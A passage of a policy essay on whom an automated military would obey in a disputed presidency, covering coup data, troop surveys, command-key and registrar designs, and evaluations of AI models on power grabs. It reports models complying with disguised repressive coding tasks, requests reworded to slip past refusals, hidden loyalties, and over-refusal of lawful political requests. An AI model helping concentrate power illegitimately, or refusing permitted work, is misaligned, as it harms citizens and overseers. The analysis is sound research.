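The conclusion rests on too many extrapolated steps to be held with confidence, but the report's argument does not depend on certainty. If robots do replace soldiers, whom they obey will depend on decisions people make beforehand, and nothing in the coup data suggests that those decisions will turn out well by default. Among other things, the report recommends spreading command of the robots among many officers, which in the ten-brigade example would break up the president's block of four.

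### The people who keep the robots running

An armed force that replaces its soldiers with machines still depends on people. Technicians repair the drones, power companies supply the bases, and network engineers maintain the links that carry orders. A claimant who had lost the loyalty of all his soldiers might still need several thousand of these people.

The power of repair crews and network engineers would depend on how quickly they could use it. The Spanish and Turkish coups were both over within a day. Drones with full batteries that had passed inspection that week could occupy a parliament before a repair crew's strike had any effect. The strike would matter more later, when the usurper had to keep the force running for months. Network engineers could act within minutes by cutting the drones' connection, although the result would depend on what the drones' builders had programmed them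 to do when disconnected.

Davidson and his colleagues reply that robots will eventually take over the maintenance too. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once factories make enough of them. They concede that machines also need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. An army could therefore spend a fairly long period with its fighting automated but its repairs still dependent on people.

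### Fewer soldiers for plotters to recruit

Automation would also leave coup plotters with fewer soldiers to recruit. A colonel who wants to march on the capital has to persuade his regiment to join him. If software runs the regiment and accepts only orders authenticated with the president's key, he has nobody to persuade, and a coup from the middle ranks becomes close to impossible unless he can steal the key. This could be a large benefit, since officers below the top have led many of the coups on record.

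Automation would also remove soldiers who might have refused to help a president seize unlawful power. It could therefore reduce coups against leaders while making self-coups easier. The net effect on democracy would depend on which danger was greater in a particular country. For an established democracy where officers almost never rebel, automation looks harmful on balance. A country with a coup every decade might reasonably favor it, though that could change if the country elected a president who wanted to stay past his term.

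Powell and Thyne's data can't settle this, because they measure the coups that automation might prevent and leave out the self-coups it might encourage.

### Later replies

Most later work has extended the argument rather than tested it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, adds that a dictator with a loyal robot police force could suppress any later uprising. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that governments know little about the AI that companies use internally before releasing it, which would let a small group prepare a coup quickly and in secret. It also describes an unplanned takeover, in which a government comes to depend so heavily on one company's AI that political power gradually passes to the company.

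*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more skeptical. It argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself lead to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. That is a fair demand. Forethought explains well why soldiers could no longer stop a coup by refusing orders, but gives less support for the claim that courts, foreign governments, rival companies and the people who maintain the machines would all fail at the same time.

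*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether military AI could leave room for human disobedience, which it credits with helping to avert nuclear war. It suggests that each country might do best to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. A government worried about coups would have a second reason to accept such a deal, because its own soldiers could still refuse orders.

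### Why the old success rate may not carry over

The historical record comes mostly from countries that are unlikely to be the first to automate their armies. Even within those countries, a success rate near one half isn't the odds for a plotter chosen at random, because, as Capozza points out, plotters choose when to move. They wait until their prospects justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and is a poor measure of how strong governments are. He argues this is why the rate has hardly changed while attempts have become much rarer.

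If he is right, automation could make coups far easier and so increase the number of attempts without changing the success rate. Plotters who would once have waited for six brigades would move as soon as they had the key and a fair chance of two more, and perhaps half of them would still fail. For self-coups, researchers would first have to count the cases that Powell and Thyne left out.

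## Surveys of soldiers and tests of AI models on disputed orders

Coup records cover only past crises, but researchers can ask soldiers in advance which orders they would refuse. They can also put similar questions to AI models, which an automated force might use to interpret its orders.

### What American troops told researchers in 2025

Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty US troops between June 13 and June 30, 2025. Carpenter and Santoso, in *Just follow orders or obey the law*, report that only 9% would "obey any order". Another 9% didn't know, and 2% had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) announced that 80% understood their duty to disobey orders that violate the Constitution or humanitarian law, which apparently includes everyone who gave any other answer.

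Far fewer, between a third and a half, would disobey a superior's specific order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Some would confront the superior openly. Others imagined asking questions, creating a diversion, deserting or "becoming violently ill". These indirect responses resemble the slow obedience of soldiers in real coups.

Small changes to the questionnaire changed the answers considerably. Of the troops who got the nuclear question first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those whom the researchers first asked to think about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. If each version went to about half the sample, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by eight points. A soldier's answer therefore depends partly on what he has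 just been thinking about, which his commanding officer can influence in a crisis.

Carpenter and Santoso don't explain in the article how they recruited the troops, so it is hard to tell how well the 818 represent the whole force. A bigger limitation is that the questions they report are about what an order commands rather than who may give it. When the troops described how they would recognize an illegal order, more of them mentioned international law than US law. International law is a good guide to the treatment of prisoners, but soldiers can't use it to work out who won a disputed US presidential election.

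### The video of November 2025

On November 18, 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence agencies released a video in which they told troops "You can refuse illegal orders" and "You must refuse illegal orders". They released it amid American strikes on boats in the Caribbean that the government accused of smuggling drugs. President Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by death". Senator Elissa Slotkin, one of the six, said serving troops had told her they worried about their own liability. In February 2026 a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon from punishing another of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain.

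The lawmakers' advice matches the law as Carpenter and Santoso describe it. But if two claimants dispute who has the right to command, both could broadcast the same advice, each referring to the other's orders.

A week after the video, YouGov's *Military Orders* (2025) asked 1,108 American adults what a service member should do if he believed an order from the president was illegal. The share who thought the service member should not have followed the order was 54% for George W. Bush, 54% for Barack Obama, 55% for Trump and 58% for Joe Biden. These similar averages could hide partisan bias, because if Republicans were more lenient about Trump and Democrats about Biden, the two biases would cancel out. The respondents were also civilians, not the service members who would receive such orders.

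### Soldiers whose principles conflict

Most soldiers learn both to obey civilian leaders and to respect human rights, and some orders make it impossible to do both. In *Soldiers' Dilemma* (2022), Renanah Joyce studied this conflict with a survey experiment in the Armed Forces of Liberia, which the United States had helped build from scratch. When the two principles conflicted, soldiers put loyalty to their unit, the military and their shared goals first. The effect was strongest among those with the most American training. Joyce called the evidence preliminary in an earlier draft, *Mixed Messages* (2021). Liberia's small new army also may not resemble older ones.

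Still, the finding fits the way officers try to end up on the same side as one another when command is disputed, and it would help explain why Gambia's army chief changed sides so easily in 2016 and 2017. It also suggests that teaching soldiers more about law and democracy may not help much if those lessons conflict in a crisis.

### From answers to conduct

UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* quotes Carpenter as calling it "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey. Survey respondents face no punishment for saying they would refuse, whereas a soldier given a real order risks a court martial for disobeying a lawful one or obeying an unlawful one, and often has minutes to decide which it is.

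Opinions can also change within days. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports that support for leaving nuclear decisions to the president alone fell by ten percentage points among Americans with military training during a survey that ran from June 9 to June 23, 2025. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in those two weeks.

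Survey respondents also answer alone, while soldiers in a crisis can see what other soldiers are doing. Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases of disobedience and found that when some troops disobey, others find the courage to disobey more easily. Adding up private answers therefore gives a poor forecast of what an army would do, even if every respondent is honest.

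### What developers tell their models

In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude, which includes what the company wants Claude to refuse. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Under that passage, Claude should likewise refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution also gives Claude some signs of legitimacy to look for, such as whether someone gains power through a process widely recognized as fair.

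That would count against a president who forges a vote count, but Claude could not have used it to decide whom to obey in Abidjan in 2010, when each claimant to the presidency had an official body behind him and called the other's process unfair. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's position as being that its models should not erode civic participation. If OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, matches that summary, it leaves the same gap, because both claimants in a disputed election say they are defending the voters.

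It is also unclear whether armed forces get models that follow these rules. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its "mainline, general-access Claude models", and it told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern the military versions at all, but Anthropic's statement leaves open the possibility that a military model keeps the rule about illegitimate power. The public has no way to check, and Abiri is right that a rule modeled on a soldier's refusal matters most in an army. By several accounts that Abiri cites, US Central Command used Claude in March 2026 to help identify targets in Iran, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were disputing the terms of its use.

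### Tests of whether models help with power grabs

In March 2026, the political scientist Andrew Hall gave five AI models 138 requests based on methods that authoritarian rulers have used, as part of *The Dictatorship Eval*. These included requests for surveillance systems, disinformation, and ways to find and target critics. Other AI models graded the answers from one to five, and Hall counted a four or five as resistance. He had not yet checked the grades against human ones.

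Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. But when Hall disguised the request as routine work on a program plainly built for repression, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what it was for.

The coding result is the most relevant to an automated force, because a president who wants parliament surrounded can send the drone unit a list of road closures without mentioning a coup.

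Newer models seem to be much better at this. *The Alignment Tax*, on the blog Live in the Future, reproduces the test's leaderboard as of July 20, 2026, when it covered 20 models and 103 private scenarios. Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 tied for the highest resistance rate at 91.3%, followed closely by Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol had 85.4%, Grok 4.5 had 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 53.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 11.7%. In scenarios where the harm emerged gradually over several coding requests, Fable 5 resisted 22 times out of 24. These figures are secondhand and may not all be reliable, since the blog gives Llama 4 Maverick a score of zero overall but a perfect score on direct requests.

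In a study published in October 2026, Martorell and colleagues tested 24 models, half from American and half from Chinese developers. They used 576 requests that would shift power and 192 control requests that would not. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of requests to take power from someone without gaining any, and 23.6% of power grabs, in which the user gains what the other party loses. Individual models' average refusal rates for such requests ranged from about 1% to 35%.

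The models refused only 23.6% of requests for help with power grabs, but this is little evidence of how they would respond to a coup, because the researchers left out all illegal means and many of the requests are fairly ordinary, such as help with winning a promotion that would displace the person above. It is more reassuring that refusals rose from 13.8% when the loser was one person to 41.3% when it was a whole society. The models answered a single message with their reasoning switched off, and in a smaller check on eight models, reasoning made them refuse less often.

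The odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab also roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. In an automated force, many orders would reach a model through other programs, so the same order could get a different response depending on who or what relayed it.

### Names and official rules

A model that judged legitimacy fairly would treat two claimants alike if only their names differed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a similar test using ordinary citizens' requests for help with peaceful, lawful politics. They changed only the names of the cities and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. The Chinese-developed models, which included DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max, refused substantially more often when the request concerned China.

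This is strong evidence that names matter to these models, because nothing else in the requests changed. The study's evidence that Chinese models are more cautious about politics than American ones is much weaker, because the difference vanished when the researchers dropped two permissive American models.

The Chinese-developed models were also more likely to refuse requests to organize people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organizing was peaceful and supported the government. Such a model might refuse to help an elected president call citizens into the streets against a coup, as Erdoğan did in 2016.

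Other tests suggest that models defer too readily to whoever makes the rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refuse to help users evade rules even when the authority behind the rules is illegitimate. The South Korean lawmakers who climbed their parliament's fence in 2024 were evading a rule issued in an official proclamation. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that models refused 34% of requests for flyers and poems critical of authorities in places that restrict speech, compared with 14% in more permissive places. A model that behaved this way in a dispute over command would tend to favor the claimant who controlled the government's official channels and had the harsher laws.

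### A test with two claimants

In each of these tests, one person asks for help and the model decides whether to give it, so none of them makes a model choose between two plausible claimants. A drone unit that receives contradictory orders from two presidents can't avoid the problem by refusing both, because a standstill usually helps whoever already holds the government buildings.

A better test would put the model in charge of such a unit and send it orders with valid codes from both sides, together with documents and news reports. The tester would write several versions of one fictional crisis:

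| Version | What the model receives | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Clear case | Ms. A has a genuine certificate and a final court ruling; Mr. B has only codes that still work | Obey A's lawful orders |
| Names swapped | The same documents, now in B's favor | Obey B's lawful orders |
| Forgery | The clear case, plus a false court ruling for B | Still obey A |
| False news | The clear case, then a report that A has died, then a correction | Wait for confirmation, and end up obeying A |
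| Real conflict | Two official bodies with a claim to the final word name different winners | Follow the default behavior its builders chose |

The tester should swap parties, sexes, regions and countries as well as names, and use both real and invented countries, since the Chinese models behaved differently when the request named China. Some orders should arrive as routing instructions or computer code, because Hall's models failed on those. The tester should also send the same news in a different sequence. If the facts are the same at the end but the model's answer changes, the answer depends on which claimant's message came first.

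The scoring has to cover consistency as well as refusal. Suppose the tester writes 100 clear cases and, for each, a version with the parties swapped. A model that always obeys one party's candidate chooses the rightful claimant in exactly half of the 200 scenarios, and a model that picks at random does the same on average. The tester can distinguish them by counting the pairs in which a model gets both versions right, which is about 25 for the random model and none for the partisan one. The tester also has to count how often a model refuses the rightful president's lawful orders, because a model that refuses every order is perfectly consistent but useless to her.

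Researchers could give officers the same scenarios as the AI models, with the names swapped for half of the officers. This would allow a much better comparison between soldiers and machines than the present surveys and tests, which use different questions. To learn anything about real forces, however, testers would need the military versions of the models as well as the public ones.

### Copies that make the same mistake

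Even if a model did better than the average soldier on such a test, an army of its copies might be more dangerous than a human army. If an unlawful order has to pass through ten people, each with a one-third chance of stopping it (the low end of the Massachusetts range), and they decide independently, it gets through 1.7% of the time. If it has to pass through ten copies of a model that refuses nine unlawful orders out of ten, and the copies always make the same decision, it gets through 10% of the time.

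The real difference would be smaller, because soldiers don't decide independently and copies of a model can disagree. Most systems generate their answers with some randomness, and each copy may receive different information. But a claimant could privately test thousands of phrasings on one copy and then send the phrasing that works to all of them, which he couldn't do with a regiment. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around by rewording a request.

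Uniformity has advantages too. If testers find that a model favors one party, its developers can correct every copy, whereas an army would have to retrain thousands of officers individually. Testing one copy also provides good evidence about the others, though it may miss the kind of hidden loyalty Forethought warns about.

An army could use models from several developers to make shared mistakes less likely. Results from Martorell and colleagues suggest that this would reduce some biases but not others. Most models refused more often in some languages than in others, but they barely agreed on which languages, so a mixed force would average out much of that bias. However, when the researchers swapped the countries of the user and the other party, both American and Chinese models were more willing to help take power from the United States and its allies than from China and its allies. Adding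 more models would not cancel this bias, because most of them share it.

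## How a machine could tell who holds command

Engineers can build an automated force to verify orders with cryptographic keys and signatures, as they already do for bank payments, so that an AI model doesn't have to choose between two presidents. But somebody first has to give the key to a particular person, and in a disputed presidency the two sides disagree about who that should be.

Designers have roughly four ways to let a machine determine who holds command. The simplest is to have it obey whoever holds the right key. Technicians store a public key in every drone and give the president the matching secret key, and each drone acts on any order signed with that secret key. When a new president takes over, the system's custodians make a new pair of keys and send the public one to every drone, signed with their own master key. Anyone who holds that master key can install any commander,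 so in a disputed succession the custodians would have more influence than most generals.

An authority record moves that power to a body the public can see. The record is a short statement, signed by that body, that gives the commander's name and public key, a serial number and an expiry time. Each unit accepts orders only from the key in its newest record. If a president loses his device or an election, the body issues a new record, and units that receive it stop accepting the old key, so nobody has to take the key from him. The body has to renew the record before it expires, say once a day. Without an expiry time, a unit that lost contact in December could still be obeying the old president in March.

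The builders could instead let the AI in each unit judge for itself. It would read the constitution, statutes, court rulings and news, work out who holds the office and whether the order is lawful, and then obey or refuse.

Finally, an army could operate without a single point of command. Each small group of drones would accept orders only from its own officer, and the president would have to persuade or instruct those officers, as presidents do now. Forethought recommends spreading command this way. For larger operations, the software could require several officers' keys at once.

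### The designs in four situations

The table shows how each design would respond to situations modeled on Reagan's surgery in 1981, Gorbachev's isolation in 1991, the two declared winners in Côte d'Ivoire in 2010 and Yoon's orders in 2024.

| Situation | Obey the keys | Obey the authority record | Let the machine judge | Split the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President in surgery | Nobody can give orders, unless the vice president has keys, which then work whether or not he has the right to use them | Lists the president until the body signs a record for the vice president | Can recognize that the president is unconscious, but may switch before anyone has legally transferred power | Officers continue under existing orders; large new operations wait |
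| President cut off by plotters | Obeys the plotters if they have his device or another working key | Ignores the plotters unless they control the signers | Resists if it has independent sources; follows the plotters if they control what it reads | Plotters have to win over many officers |
| Two certified winners | Obeys whichever winner the custodians gave keys to, or both in turn | Obeys one winner if the body agrees on a name, and nobody if it can't | Picks a winner on its own reading of the constitution | Officers may pick different winners and fight each other |
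| Lawful president, unlawful orders | Obeys | Obeys | Can refuse, but may also refuse lawful orders | Officers can refuse, but a few willing ones may be enough |

No method in the table works well in every situation. The keys do worst, because they fail in the last three situations and work in the first only if someone has planned for it. The authority record is the best way to establish who commands if the signers are free and can agree, but it doesn't restrict what the commander orders.

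Splitting command among officers protects better against large operations than small ones. Suppose 20 officers each control one group, and each has a 30% chance of carrying out an unlawful order, independently of the others. If the operation needs 12 groups, the president has about a 0.5% chance of getting them. If five groups are enough to close a parliament, his chance is 76%. Both figures assume he can't tell beforehand which officers to promote. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many such protections on the way to seizing power. In this example, he could start by putting one loyal officer in charge of several groups.

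### Two machines in charge

Computer engineers call their version of the two-presidents problem "split brain". Suppose an airline keeps its bookings on a main server, with a second server ready to take over if the main one fails. If the cable between them breaks, the second server stops receiving signals, just as it would if the main one had crashed, so it takes over. But the main server is still running, and both sell the last seat on the same flight. Gorbachev's silence at Foros was ambiguous in the same way, because he could have been incapacitated or only cut off.

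The usual remedy is to use an odd number of machines, let a majority choose the leader, and number each leader's term. An authority record could work the same way. Suppose five registrars each have a signing key, and the software follows three rules:

1. Each registrar signs at most one name for each term number.
2. A unit accepts a new record if it has three registrars' signatures and a higher number than the record it already holds.
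3. Every order carries the number of the record it relies on, and a unit rejects any order with a lower number than its own record.

The outgoing president holds term 41. At noon on inauguration day, three of the five registrars sign record 42, which names his successor. The other two are out of contact. A unit that receives record 42 switches to the new president at once. It then rejects any order numbered 41, whether the old president has just sent it or sent it that morning and it arrived late.

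He can't get a rival record numbered 42 either. He would need signatures from three of the five registrars, but three have already signed for his successor, so at least one would have to sign twice for the same term. He could try for term 43, but at least one of the registrars who signed for his successor would have to change sides.

Suppose jamming leaves a unit in contact with only two registrars. It can still check the signatures on record 42, but it can't tell whether 42 is the newest record, because the other three may have signed record 43 an hour ago. (If it could reach any three registrars, at least one of them would have signed the newer record.) It can keep obeying record 42 until it expires and risk obeying a president who has lost office, or stop early and risk abandoning the right one. With daily renewal, the unit can obey the wrong president for at most a day. But two registrars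 can't renew the record, so an enemy who keeps up the jamming can leave the unit with no valid commander within a day, and the unit then falls back on its default behavior.

Three registrars who sign at gunpoint are a worse problem, because the record they produce looks valid. They sign record 43 for the plotters' candidate, and because the signatures are authentic, units obey him and reject the rightful president's orders as out of date. If loyal troops free the registrars, the registrars can sign record 44 to reinstate the president, unless the plotters made them give the false record the highest number the software can store, so that no later record could replace it. Builders could prevent this by having units demand all the missing records before they accept a jump in the numbers.

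The airline's remedy also assumes machines that fail by stopping. A registrar can cheat. If one of them signs for both candidates and the other four are evenly divided, each candidate has three signatures for the same term. Requiring more signatures makes this harder, but it also makes a lawful handover easier to block:

| Signatures needed, out of five | Registrars who must sign twice to create two valid records | Registrars plotters must coerce to install their candidate | Registrars who can block a handover by refusing or vanishing |
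|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

A country that mainly fears plotters might require four of the five registrars to approve a record. A country that fears a president who won't leave might prefer three, because under a rule of four he needs only two friendly registrars to keep his successor from getting a record. He couldn't renew his own record without the other registrars, so the automated force would obey nobody, but that might suit him if he also had human troops.

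Even when everything works, requiring a majority of registrars ensures only that all units obey the same person. In Côte d'Ivoire, if three registrars had followed the Constitutional Council and two the electoral commission, every automated unit would have fought for Gbagbo, even though he had lost the vote.

### Machines that read the law

*Law-Following AI*, by the legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), is the best-developed proposal for machines that would refuse a rightful president's unlawful orders. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. It also argues that a government staffed largely by agents without that limit, which it calls "AI henchmen", would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny, because such agents may follow unlawful orders more readily than human employees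 do.

O'Keefe and colleagues think that AI progress has made it unnecessary for programmers to translate a few legal rules into code, the approach lawyers used to imagine. Current models can already reason about statutes and cases in ordinary language with some reliability, and future agents should be able to find the applicable law, keep track of changes and consult lawyers in hard cases.

The idea has a parallel in the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues, who point out that this law assumes agents "maintain an independent obligation to follow the law". An accountant who commits fraud for his employer is still liable for it, but software that replaces him has no such liability unless someone designs an equivalent.

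Punishment afterwards is a poor substitute when the government itself breaks the law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) lists some reasons: officials have immunities, public money pays the damages, and a president may pardon the people who carried out his orders. AI agents also do not fear prison or disgrace. Few of the more than 40 scholars at the Cambridge workshop disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones. The argument is even stronger for an automated force in a self-coup, because a court can punish a usurper only if he loses.

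Supporters also prefer law to morality as a guide for machines because the law has settled ways of resolving disagreements about what it means. That reason is usually good, but it is much weaker in a dispute over the presidency. The Ivorian Constitutional Council and, in 1993, the Russian Constitutional Court both had the job of resolving such disagreements, and neither court's ruling ended the dispute. Courts may also need days or weeks to rule, while a drone unit with two contradictory orders may have minutes to act.

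Laws written for people may fit machines badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when humans do them but harmful when AI systems do them faster or on a larger scale. Suppose the law lets the army close streets in an emergency. A company of soldiers might need two hours to close every road to parliament, long enough for most members to get in. A drone swarm acting under the same law might close them all before any member had left home. Many laws also depend on what a person intended or knew, and there is no agreement on what it would mean for a drone to know that it was helping a coup.

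### Should robots refuse?

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), Grimal and Pollard argue that future battlefield AI should refuse manifestly unlawful orders, as well as orders that comply with the laws of war but show human error. Several independent systems would each check one thing, such as whether the target is the right one, whether the harm to civilians is disproportionate, or whether the commander is acting out of revenge or self-preservation. They apply the idea to an order to launch nuclear weapons.

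A system that refused orders from a vengeful president would give a veto to whoever decided what counts as vengeful, and such a president may still be right that the country is under attack. Someone in Harold Hering's position might nonetheless have welcomed a check on the president's motives.

Armies differ on when soldiers may refuse orders. According to Grimal and Pollard, an American soldier may disobey only if the act is clearly unlawful, while Germany requires an order to be compatible with human dignity and of use for service. A drone following the German standard would therefore refuse more often than one following the American standard. Neither standard would have helped a unit in Abidjan choose between ordinary orders from the two rival presidents.

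Some scholars, as Grimal and Pollard acknowledge in a footnote, object that refusing an order takes agency and nuanced reasoning, which machines lack. This objection was more persuasive in 2021 than it is now, at least about reasoning, and an army can test whether a drone refuses the right orders without settling whether it has agency. The more practical worry is whether machines refuse consistently, as Hall's disguised coding requests showed.

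Grimal and Pollard compare robot refusal to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which overrides a pilot who has pulled the nose up too far. They also note a counterexample, the Boeing 737 Max, which regulators grounded in 2019 after its anti-stall system malfunctioned. In both crashes that led to the grounding, the system acted on false readings from a single sensor and kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

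### Forged evidence

A machine that read the news to find out who was president could act on false reports, as the 737 Max's flight software acted on false sensor readings, except that here someone would be supplying the falsehoods deliberately. Signatures can protect against some of them. If courts sign their rulings, the machine can detect a forged one. But a signature shows who issued a statement, not whether it is true, so it can't establish that a president is healthy. Soviet radio did announce that Gorbachev was ill when he wasn't, and a frightened doctor could have signed a certificate confirming the illness.

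The officers at Foros doubted the story on the radio because nobody had canceled Gorbachev's flight to Moscow. An AI system might make the same inference, perhaps faster, if it could see the flight schedule. But plotters who had planned ahead would cut off its access to everything except the radio announcement.

### The machine as judge of the constitution

Even with perfect evidence, the machine would have to interpret the rules. The Twenty-fifth Amendment is unclear about who holds power during its four-day period, and an AI system that had read the scholarship would probably conclude that the vice president does. The Supreme Court might later disagree, but by then the drones would have obeyed the vice president for several days and power would already have changed hands.

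Judges hear both sides, publish their reasons and then depend on other people to carry out the judgment. An automated force that interpreted the constitution would enforce its interpretation itself, everywhere at once and within seconds. The developer's training choices would partly determine that interpretation, and whoever controlled the software updates could change it.

Asking a human in hard cases is a sensible rule for an AI agent that does a company's taxes, but it would be less useful in a disputed presidency, because each claimant would have his own attorney general ready with an answer. There may also be little time to ask. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted targeting, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,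 critics warn*). They were talking about targets, but a person who has seconds to approve a strike also has no time to look into who won an election.

A safer design would give the machine no say over who is president and have it refuse a short list of orders no matter who gives them, such as orders to fire on the legislature or keep its members out. This rule doesn't depend on identifying the rightful president, and it would have covered Yoon's reported orders.

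Some interpretation would still be needed. Sealing parliament might save members' lives if gunmen were inside, but a president who wanted it sealed for other reasons could falsely report gunmen. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for governments to verify, before entrusting agents with power, that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. For an automated force, the tests should include false emergencies and orders from the highest level of command.

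### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a system that combines parts of several designs. The system, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, ties every AI agent to a person or organization that answers for it. The proposal is aimed mainly at banks and other companies, but it includes a chapter on defense.

The armed forces would register each autonomous system with an independent registry, which would link it to the defense department. Officers would write the rules of engagement and the mission plan in ordinary language and could attach machine-readable rules to individual paragraphs. Before each act, a component called the legal interlock would compare the act with those rules and allow it, refuse it or refer it to a named human. In a drone, this check could run on a dedicated chip, so it would still work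 when the radio link is down.

Authority passes down a chain of credentials. Australian defense policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for every function that uses AI, and the architecture records that officer at the root of the chain. Each commander below gets a credential derived from the one above, with a ceiling on its authority. An investigator can trace any drone's act back to the officer. Revoking a credential also disables every credential derived from it, as soon as the message arrives. A drone out of contact keeps its authority only up to the limits in its mission plan. For some uses of force, the rules can also require separate approvals, for instance from a commander and a legal officer.

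This would help with many practical problems, such as a captured drone or an inquiry into who ordered a strike. It is harder to see how it would work when two people claim to head the chain of command. Blycha and colleagues do not allow anyone to register a system with ambiguous ownership, but two rival presidents would agree that the defense department owned the drones while disagreeing about who could give the department orders. A change of Accountable Officer takes effect through a signed amendment, and each president would have a defense minister willing to sign one.

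Revocation raises the same difficulty. Its triggers include an instruction from the accountable principal and "a determination of a binding authority". In Abidjan, the Constitutional Council and the UN mission could both have claimed to be that authority. Whichever side got its own officer into the root could disable every unit loyal to the other with one instruction.

A registry can also make forged evidence more dangerous. Blycha and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system that treated every source in its registry as authoritative was more vulnerable to instructions hidden in those sources than a system without the registry. Adding an integrity check and making one other change fixed the problem in the affected cases.

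Most of this is still a proposal. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper, and they describe several of the architecture's protections as design claims that still need a formal specification. Simulations now running on a supercomputer compare the harm that AI agents cause with and without the architecture, but they don't test a dispute over the presidency.

Blycha and colleagues compare their registry to a company register, which outsiders consult to identify a firm's directors. When two groups of shareholders each elect a board, a court can decide which is genuine and tell the registrar whose names to enter. A register of military commanders would also need a body above it to settle disputes. Blycha and colleagues would let each government choose between running its own register and accrediting someone else's. In a disputed presidency, one of the claimants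 would already control a government-run register.

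## Which institution should decide who commands

If the presidency is disputed, an automated force would need an arbiter, an institution that makes the final decision on who holds command. Designers can compare possible arbiters on five tests.

- **Speed.** The arbiter has to answer before the force settles the dispute by acting. In Seoul in 2024 that left less than three hours.
- **Independence.** Neither claimant should be able to appoint, dismiss or pay the people who decide, and those people should not win office through their own answer.
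- **Finality.** No other body should have the legal power to give a different answer.
- **Resistance to coercion.** Plotters should have to threaten many people, in a way that outsiders would notice.
- **Reach.** The finding has to get to the units in a form they can check, without passing through a ministry that one claimant controls.

These aims conflict. One person with a telephone can answer within minutes, but plotters then need to capture only that person. A right of appeal catches mistakes but delays the final answer.

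### Courts

Judges are the obvious candidates because they already settle disputes about who holds an office. Kenya gives its Supreme Court 14 days to rule on a challenge to a presidential election, and the ruling is final. In 2017 the court annulled the re-election of President Uhuru Kenyatta, who called the judges crooks but accepted a new vote. In 2022 four of the seven electoral commissioners disowned the result shortly before their chairman announced it, and the court unanimously upheld it within the deadline.

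A court is vulnerable because it has few members and plotters can easily find them. In 2017, the day before Kenya reran its presidential election, only two Supreme Court judges turned up to hear a request to postpone the vote, too few for the court to sit. Gunmen had shot the deputy chief justice's bodyguard the evening before.

Judges may also decline to answer, as the US Supreme Court did in *Luther v. Borden* (1849) when asked which of two rival governments of Rhode Island had been lawful. The state still used a royal charter of 1663 as its constitution, and under it most men without land could not vote. In 1841 reformers led by Thomas Dorr wrote a new constitution without the legislature's permission and put it to a vote of adult men, who approved it by a large majority. By May 1842 Rhode Island had two governors, Dorr and the charter government's Samuel King. Dorr's men tried to seize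 the arsenal in Providence, but their cannon would not fire, and the charter government declared martial law.

In June the state government's soldiers broke into the house of Martin Luther, one of Dorr's supporters, and he sued them for trespass. They answered that they had acted on its orders. Luther replied that the people had replaced that government, so its orders gave the soldiers no authority. To decide whether the soldiers were trespassers, a court would have had to decide which government was the real one.

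Chief Justice Roger Taney refused to decide which government was lawful. He reasoned that if the charter government had lost its authority in 1842, its taxes, salaries and court judgments since then were void too. A state court could hardly rule on the matter, because if it found its own government unlawful, it would have no authority to rule. Taney concluded that the Constitution leaves the choice to Congress, and that Congress had passed part of it to the president by letting him call out the militia to support a state's government against an uprising. To do that, the president must decide which government to support. President John Tyler had recognized King, and Taney wrote that if judges could overrule such a choice, the Constitution's promise to protect the states would be "a guarantee of anarchy, and not of order".

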